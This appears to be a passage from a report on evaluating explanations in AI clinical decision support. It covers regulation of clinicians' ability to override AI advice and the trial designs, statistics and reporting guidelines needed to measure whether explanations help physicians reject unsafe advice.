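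Persistence is the share of accepted corrections that still apply when they should, such as at the next dose, in a new conversation or after a software update. A correction can also persist too long. This morning's kidney result should replace the old one, but it will also be out of date within days. Invalid corrections persist as well, so the system needs a record of who changed what and a way to undo each change.

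Effort is the time clinicians spend, or the number of actions they take, per successful correction, including failed attempts. If 20 attempts take 30 seconds each and 10 succeed, the effort is one minute per successful correction. A busy physician who can override the advice in two seconds may never spend a minute correcting the system, which would leave the error in place for the next patient.

An explanation could improve any of these measures by helping clinicians find the cause of an error, or worsen them by pointing clinicians to the wrong cause. None of the clinical studies above compared the uptake of valid and invalid corrections with and without explanations.

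### What the rules require

European law mostly protects the ability to override a system's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and can stop the system. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations and stay alert to over-reliance. Ploug and Holm expect most or all healthcare AI to count as high-risk. They cite Article 13, which requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Neither article requires a system to change its advice when a clinician supplies a valid correction.

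These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, goes further for some decisions. Its Article 22, which Huang and Grote quote, gives people a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. That right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would seldom apply to advice that a physician reviews before acting.

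The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, sets out the legal conditions under which software does not count as a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. This condition gives developers a reason to supply explanations, but it does not require them to show that the explanations help clinicians catch more errors.

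Under separate FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the intended changes, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A plan for the gentamicin system could allow the manufacturer to shorten the permitted age of a kidney result if a rerun on past patients showed no harmful changes in the advice for other patients. A physician who discovered the outdated result could override the advice immediately, but would normally have to report the fault and wait for the manufacturer to correct the model.

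## Designing a study that can detect the effect of an explanation

A hospital that has bought the gentamicin system must decide whether to show physicians its explanations or only its advice. To find out which leads to better treatment, the hospital needs to compare groups of physicians who differ only in whether they see the explanation. Several of the experiments described so far gave everyone an explanation, and others changed both the explanation and the advice, so they did not isolate the explanation's effect.

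### The groups a study needs

The basic design crosses two factors. Researchers randomly assign physicians to see advice with or without its explanation, and every physician sees some sound advice and some unsafe advice. Each case should have one version with sound advice and one with unsafe advice, shown to different physicians, because otherwise the harder cases might get more of the unsafe advice.

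Researchers also have to keep the advice the same when they add the explanation, which the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues did not do. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, shows one way to do it. Participants chose a portfolio, saw a recommendation from one of two language models, and could then revise their choice. One model recommended riskier portfolios than the other, and some participants also saw a written rationale. The rationale changed only how the recommendation was presented, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the recommended portfolio.

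Two further groups make the results easier to interpret. One treats the same patients without AI, and the other sees the advice with an uninformative explanation as long as the real one. For the gentamicin system, the uninformative explanation could be a paragraph about how engineers built the software, with no mention of the patient or the drug.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Advice alone − no AI | Effect of the advice |
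| Advice with explanation − advice alone | Explanation effect |
| Advice with uninformative text − advice alone | Effect of having something to read |
| Advice with explanation − advice with uninformative text | Effect of what the explanation contains |
| Advice with explanation − no AI | Effect of advice and explanation together |

The last comparison cannot show an explanation effect because it is the sum of the first two. An experiment on insulin doses illustrates the problem. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to set doses for 40 cases without AI, then with an AI system's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The average distance from the dose chosen by a panel of three specialists fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89:

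total improvement = (1.14 − 1.01) + (1.01 − 0.89) = 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.25 units

Only the total improvement, from no AI to AI with explanations, was statistically significant. The explanation's share of it, 0.12 units, could be due to chance. All the clinicians also went through the three stages in the same order, at least a week apart, with the same cases, so some of the final improvement may have come from seeing a patient for the third time.

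A larger trial in diagnosis could isolate the effect of explanations, although its headline result does not. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% with AI predictions and explanations, compared with their accuracy without AI. This figure combines the effect of the predictions with that of the explanations. The trial could separate them because, according to The Hospitalist, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

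Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from models that researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not reduce the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly showed that the models were relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density. This is strong evidence against assuming that clinicians will reject a prediction whenever an explanation reveals a bad reason for it.

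Researchers have made these comparisons for years. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared no AI, predictions alone and predictions with explanations in a two-choice task. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) also used both no AI and predictions alone as baselines.

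Uninformative explanations are less common as controls, although they can affect people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one study in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier and another in which they could cause misplaced trust. The placebo explanation in Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment was only a short statement. A placebo as long as the real explanation is better because it also controls for the time physicians spend reading.

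He et al. tested a different control in ten cases. They made "faulty" explanations by shuffling the factors and their contributions, but left the recommended dose unchanged. The benefit of the explained system shrank and in some cases reversed, particularly for junior doctors. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may reflect lower confidence rather than worse doses. Researchers can use faulty explanations to measure how much damage a wrong reason can do, and uninformative ones to measure how much of an explanation's effect comes from its mere presence.

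### Discrimination as a difference of differences

An explanation improves discrimination if it helps physicians tell sound advice from unsafe advice. To measure this, researchers compare its effects on the two:

effect on discrimination = (change in sound advice followed) − (change in unsafe advice followed)

In a hypothetical trial, physicians order the recommended treatment at these rates. For the group without AI, the rate is the share of physicians who chose the treatment the system would have recommended.

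| | Advice is sound | Advice is unsafe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55% | 15% | 40 points |
| Advice alone | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Advice with uninformative text | 76% | 47% | 29 points |
| Advice with explanation | 82% | 42% | 40 points |

Compared with advice alone, the explanation improves discrimination by 10 points:

(82 − 70) − (42 − 40) = 12 − 2 = 10

Having any text to read, even uninformative text, raises the rate at which physicians follow unsafe advice by 7 points. The content of the real explanation then lowers it by 5, so physicians who read the explanation are still slightly more likely to follow unsafe advice than those given no explanation. Without the uninformative text as a comparison, a researcher might conclude that the content offers no protection. A designer who saw both effects might try to present the same content less persuasively.

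Comparing the explained system with no AI would hide all of this, because both rates rise by 27 points and the effect on discrimination appears to be zero.

Researchers need to test directly whether explanations increase how often people follow correct advice more than how often they follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several types of data, explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was statistically significant, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was not. The two increases differ by only 2.4 percentage points, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

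The choice of scale can also matter. If an explanation raises the following of sound advice from 90% to 95% and of unsafe advice from 50% to 55%, discrimination appears unchanged in percentage points. But the odds of following sound advice roughly double, while the odds of following unsafe advice rise by only about a fifth. Percentage points are usually easier to connect to patients, since each point is the same number of orders, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

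With equal groups, detecting a difference of differences takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because each of the four averages comes from only a quarter of the data. A study just large enough to detect an overall effect will therefore usually be too small to show whether an explanation improves discrimination.

### Choices that can change the result

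Many researchers record a physician's judgement before showing the advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* did this with 50 physicians, who proposed a plan for a patient with chest pain and could revise it after consulting an AI system. A recorded first judgement shows whether the advice changed a physician's mind. It also removes a lot of noise, because physicians in the simulation by Festor and colleagues chose widely different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice.

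Asking physicians to write down a judgement before they see the advice may make them defend that judgement. A trial that does this could underestimate over-reliance if the hospital's software shows the advice as soon as a physician opens the order screen. The trial should follow the sequence that the hospital would use, or randomly assign some physicians to each sequence. Physicians may also improve a plan just by looking at it twice, so some should reconsider their plans without any advice.

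The share of wrong advice varies greatly between studies. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper. Without wrong advice, a study can measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* used an AI list that omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of 16 cases. A non-medical experiment, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), set the AI's accuracy at exactly 80% to roughly match the participants' own, so that they would have no extra reason to follow or ignore it.

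If only 5% of a real system's advice is unsafe, a physician who treats 12 patients in an experiment will probably see one unsafe recommendation or none. Making half the advice unsafe gives researchers far more cases to study, but physicians may notice and start to distrust all the advice, which they would not do on the ward. Researchers can vary the share of unsafe advice between physicians and check whether the effect of the explanation changes. If it does not, they can use the ward's actual rate of unsafe advice to calculate expected harm.

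Invented patients have no outcomes, so experiments with written cases must rely on expert panels as the standard for a good decision. But insulin doses that are 0.12 units closer to a panel's would not necessarily control blood sugar better. He and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting a dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the panel's and changed in the same direction. By this measure, 81.9% of doses were acceptable with advice alone and 84.8% with the explanation, again not a significant difference.

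A ward trial should use both patients' outcomes and a panel's assessments, because outcomes are a better final test but a noisier one. The panel members should not know which physicians saw explanations.

Clinicians' experience could strengthen or weaken the effect of an explanation. Senior physicians can check an explanation more easily but may need it less. In the insulin study, accuracy improved significantly for junior clinicians but not for senior ones. With four clinicians in each group, this result justifies further study but doesn't establish an effect of experience. Nagendran and colleagues found little relationship between years of experience and how closely 86 intensive-care doctors followed AI doses. Researchers should randomise junior and senior physicians separately and test whether the explanation's effect differs between them.

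Time pressure is easy to overlook. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* gave participants two minutes for each case. The physicians studied by Sivaraman and colleagues took a median of 106 seconds without being rushed in the same way. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment took an average of 79 seconds with advice alone and 83 with an explanation, a difference that chance could easily explain, so they must have read the explanations very quickly or hardly at all.

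*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which the explanation and evidence disappeared when time ran out. Participants could accept the AI's verdict, reject it, or choose to "do more research". A treatment study should offer a similar third option, because a physician who reads a doubtful explanation may reasonably order a blood test or call a colleague.

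### The first session and the sixth month

Most experiments last less than an hour, but a hospital may use a system for years. Physicians might read the first 20 explanations carefully and then stop because they have learned that the advice is usually right. They might instead use the explanations to learn where the system tends to fail.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with algorithmic help. Only 51 assessed whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted after the help ended. They recommend estimating four quantities at any given time:

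- The immediate effect compares people using the tool for the first time with people who have never used it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have used it all along with those using it for the first time.
- The global effect compares people who have used it all along with those who have never used it, and equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

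Wang and Baiocchi define these for algorithmic assistance as a whole. To apply them to explanations, researchers can give every physician the advice throughout and vary only the explanation. In an invented trial, physicians follow unsafe advice at these rates in the sixth month:

| Explanations before the sixth month | Explanation in the sixth month | Unsafe advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 40% |
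| Never | Yes | 30% |
| Always | Yes | 45% |
| Always | No | 50% |

immediate effect = 30 − 40 = −10 points

habituation effect = 45 − 30 = +15 points

global effect = 45 − 40 = +5 points

skilling effect = 50 − 40 = +10 points

A one-hour experiment would show that explanations protect patients, but a hospital that relied on this result would end up with more dangerous orders. The skilling effect suggests that physicians have also become worse at checking unexplained advice, which would matter if a software update removed the explanations. Explanations could instead confuse physicians at first but help after some practice, in which case the hospital should train physicians before the system goes live.

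Some trials randomise each decision, so that the same physician sees an explanation for one patient and not for the next. This makes efficient use of few physicians but mixes up the four effects, because what a physician learns from one explanation affects later decisions. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the resulting error for a simple model in which people increasingly agree with the algorithm. In a long trial:

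error in the global effect = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × g

Here p is the share of decisions made with assistance, a is the share of recommendations that are right, and g is how much full exposure raises agreement. If p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and g = 0.2, the trial underestimates the long-run gain in correct decisions by 6 percentage points. In this model, growing deference raises accuracy because the algorithm is usually right. But deference would also make people follow more of the algorithm's errors, so a safety study should calculate the bias for unsafe advice separately.

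They propose a "stepped double wedge" instead, in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, some start at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. Researchers can then estimate all four effects without that bias, but they need many clinicians. In simulations with growing agreement, the design had a lower total error than randomising each decision only if there were at least about 175 clinicians when g was 0.2, or about 833 when g was 0.1. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

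A smaller trial could show explanations to one of two groups for six months, then switch the display for half of each group. This would provide all four estimates for the sixth month, but not for earlier months. Wang and Baiocchi's method also assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation and does not change during the trial. Language models often violate both assumptions, so a trial of one should at least use the same version throughout.

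### Why severe harm is hard to study

If none of 300 decisions in a trial causes severe harm, the true rate could still be about 1%. For independent decisions with a true rate r:

chance of seeing no severe harm = (1 − r)³⁰⁰

If 1% of decisions led to severe harm, a trial of 300 decisions would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of recording no severe harms. A trial with that result therefore puts the upper 95% bound on the rate at about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no harms are observed, the bound is 3 divided by the number of decisions. A hospital that makes 10,000 such decisions a year could have about 100 severe harms a year and still be consistent with the trial's result.

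Comparing two groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe harm from 4% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level:

decisions per group = 7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula assumes independent decisions, but a physician who misreads one explanation may misread the next. When researchers assign physicians to groups, they must multiply the number by:

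1 + (decisions per physician − 1) × correlation between a physician's decisions

The multiplier is 2.35 if each physician makes 28 decisions, the median in Wang and Baiocchi's review, and the correlation is a modest 0.05. Each group then needs about 2,680 decisions from 96 physicians, whereas 41 physicians would be enough if the decisions were independent. Having each physician work both with and without explanations would reduce these numbers but introduce the carry-over problem described above.

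Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by measuring a more common event that leads to severe harm, such as clinicians following unsafe advice. If clinicians follow 40% of unsafe recommendations in one group and 30% in the other, detecting the difference takes only about 350 unsafe recommendations per group, before allowing for correlation among them. This is the best reason to plant unsafe advice in an experiment, but the method works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the ones that severely harm patients.

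### One score or a ranked series of tests

Safety, completeness and revision can give conflicting results. In this invented trial, each group makes 1,000 decisions:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with potential for severe harm | 2% | 3% |
| Plan completeness | 66% | 78% |
| Evidence-sensitive revision | 50 points | 62 points |

One option is a composite score. If the researchers give half the weight to avoiding severe harm, 30% to completeness and 20% to revision, the results are:

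advice alone: 0.5 × 98 + 0.3 × 66 + 0.2 × 50 = 78.8

advice with explanation: 0.5 × 97 + 0.3 × 78 + 0.2 × 62 = 84.3

The composite score is 5.5 points better with the explanation. A composite uses all the data, so it can detect a modest overall benefit in a trial too small to test each measure well. It also allows trade-offs like those physicians make when they accept a small risk for a large benefit.

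However, the trade-off in this example is indefensible. The explanation would still have the better score if severe harm rose from 2% to almost 14%, even though avoiding severe harm has the largest weight. The researchers could increase that weight, but the score would then depend mainly on the rarest and least precisely measured events. A composite would also count severe omissions twice.

In a ranked scheme, researchers first test whether the explanation increases severe harm. If they can rule out an increase, they test completeness, and if that improves, they test revision. Because they stop at the first failure, they can use the ordinary significance level at each step without raising the overall chance of a false positive.

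No trial can prove that an explanation causes no increase in severe harm, so the researchers must decide in advance how large an increase they need to rule out. Suppose they choose one percentage point. In the invented trial, severe harm rose by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.4. Because the interval includes increases larger than one point, the explanation fails the first test, and the large gain in completeness does not count towards approval.

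This rule protects patients from an explanation that improves other outcomes but increases severe harm, but it can also reject a good explanation. The interval is compatible with a small fall in severe harm, and the more complete plans might have prevented many moderate injuries. Even if the true rate of severe harm were 2% in both groups, ruling out a one-percentage-point increase with 80% power would take about 3,080 decisions per group. Choosing the one-point limit is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights in a composite outcome.

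The ranked scheme is the better basis for deciding whether to use an explanation in patient care, because a hospital should be able to see easily whether severe harm increased. A composite is more useful earlier, when designers are choosing between versions of an explanation and can investigate warning signs before a larger trial. With either method, researchers should publish the results for each outcome separately.

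### From written cases to the ward

Studies using written cases are the cheapest to start with. Researchers can recruit hundreds of physicians, show them all the same cases and include unsafe advice without endangering anyone. They can measure the physicians' choices and the potential harm, but not whether a tired physician would open the explanation during a night shift.

Simulation, as in Festor and colleagues' mock ward, adds some of that realism. Researchers can interrupt physicians or give them new test results to see whether they revise their plans. Each session takes staff and equipment, so simulations usually include too few decisions to measure rare errors.

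The next step is silent running, in which the system produces advice for real patients but does not show it to clinicians. This can show how often the advice is unsafe in that hospital, whether explanations still make sense when records are incomplete, and how many patients a trial would need. Wang and Baiocchi point out that recording hidden recommendations lets researchers determine what the system would have advised in a trial's control group. Silent running cannot measure the effect of explanations, because clinicians do not see them.

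A ward trial can measure actual harm, the time it takes to change a plan and the effects of long-term use. Researchers cannot ethically plant unsafe advice there, so they have to wait for the system's own errors and have a panel identify them. Explanations can also influence care in the comparison group, because physicians talk to one another and a doctor on the night shift may inherit a plan that a colleague made after reading an explanation. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this influence but requires many more patients.

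Some clinicians may never read the explanations. The insulin system developed by He and colleagues has run at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, and clinicians must click "Expand explanation" to see the ten most important factors. A trial of such a system could show the button to some clinicians and hide it from others. It should compare everyone offered the button, whether or not they click it, with everyone not offered it, because those who click may be more careful or have more difficult patients.

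### What reporting guidelines ask about explanations

DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale studies of AI decision support with real patients. Vasey (2022) describes its 27 items as minimum reporting standards, agreed in a process involving 151 experts from 18 countries. Under the checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should identify the intended users and explain how the system will fit into care. The checklist also suggests that the abstract mention key safety endpoints and the human factors evaluated.

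The DECIDE-AI experts considered an item on whether people can interpret the system's output but left it out. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* explains that a system's clinical value may not depend on its interpretability. This is reasonable for a guideline that covers every kind of system, but it lets researchers follow DECIDE-AI without testing whether their explanations have any effect. The Publication Plan's *DECIDE-AI* (2022) suggests that future versions may cover interpretability and trust.

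SPIRIT-AI is the guideline for the protocols of randomised trials involving AI, and CONSORT-AI is the guideline for their final reports. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review from October 2026, CONSORT-AI covers the interaction between people and the AI, the skills users need and the analysis of errors. An explanation could come under interaction, but only if the researchers treat it as part of that. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updates the guideline for randomised trials of any healthcare treatment and is not specific to AI.

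To let readers judge the effect of an explanation, researchers therefore have to report more than the guidelines clearly require. Readers need the explanation as clinicians saw it, the method that produced it, how often clinicians opened it, and separate results for sound and unsafe advice.

### Trials with real patients

A limited search of PubMed for work published since 2025 found no trial with real patients that randomised the explanation. One may exist elsewhere or under different search terms. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, still calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and information about uncertainty.

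Large trials of AI advice in working hospitals are possible. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China. The researchers randomised whether patients had access to a chatbot before seeing a physician. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and their care shifted in the same directions.

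That experiment measured the effect of access to the chatbot, including any reasons it gave, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reasons. Its two-layer design did let the researchers compare patients of the same physician and check whether the chatbot also changed the care of patients without access. A trial of explanations would need a similar check, because a physician who learns from one patient's explanation that the system ignores kidney function will remember this when treating the next patient.
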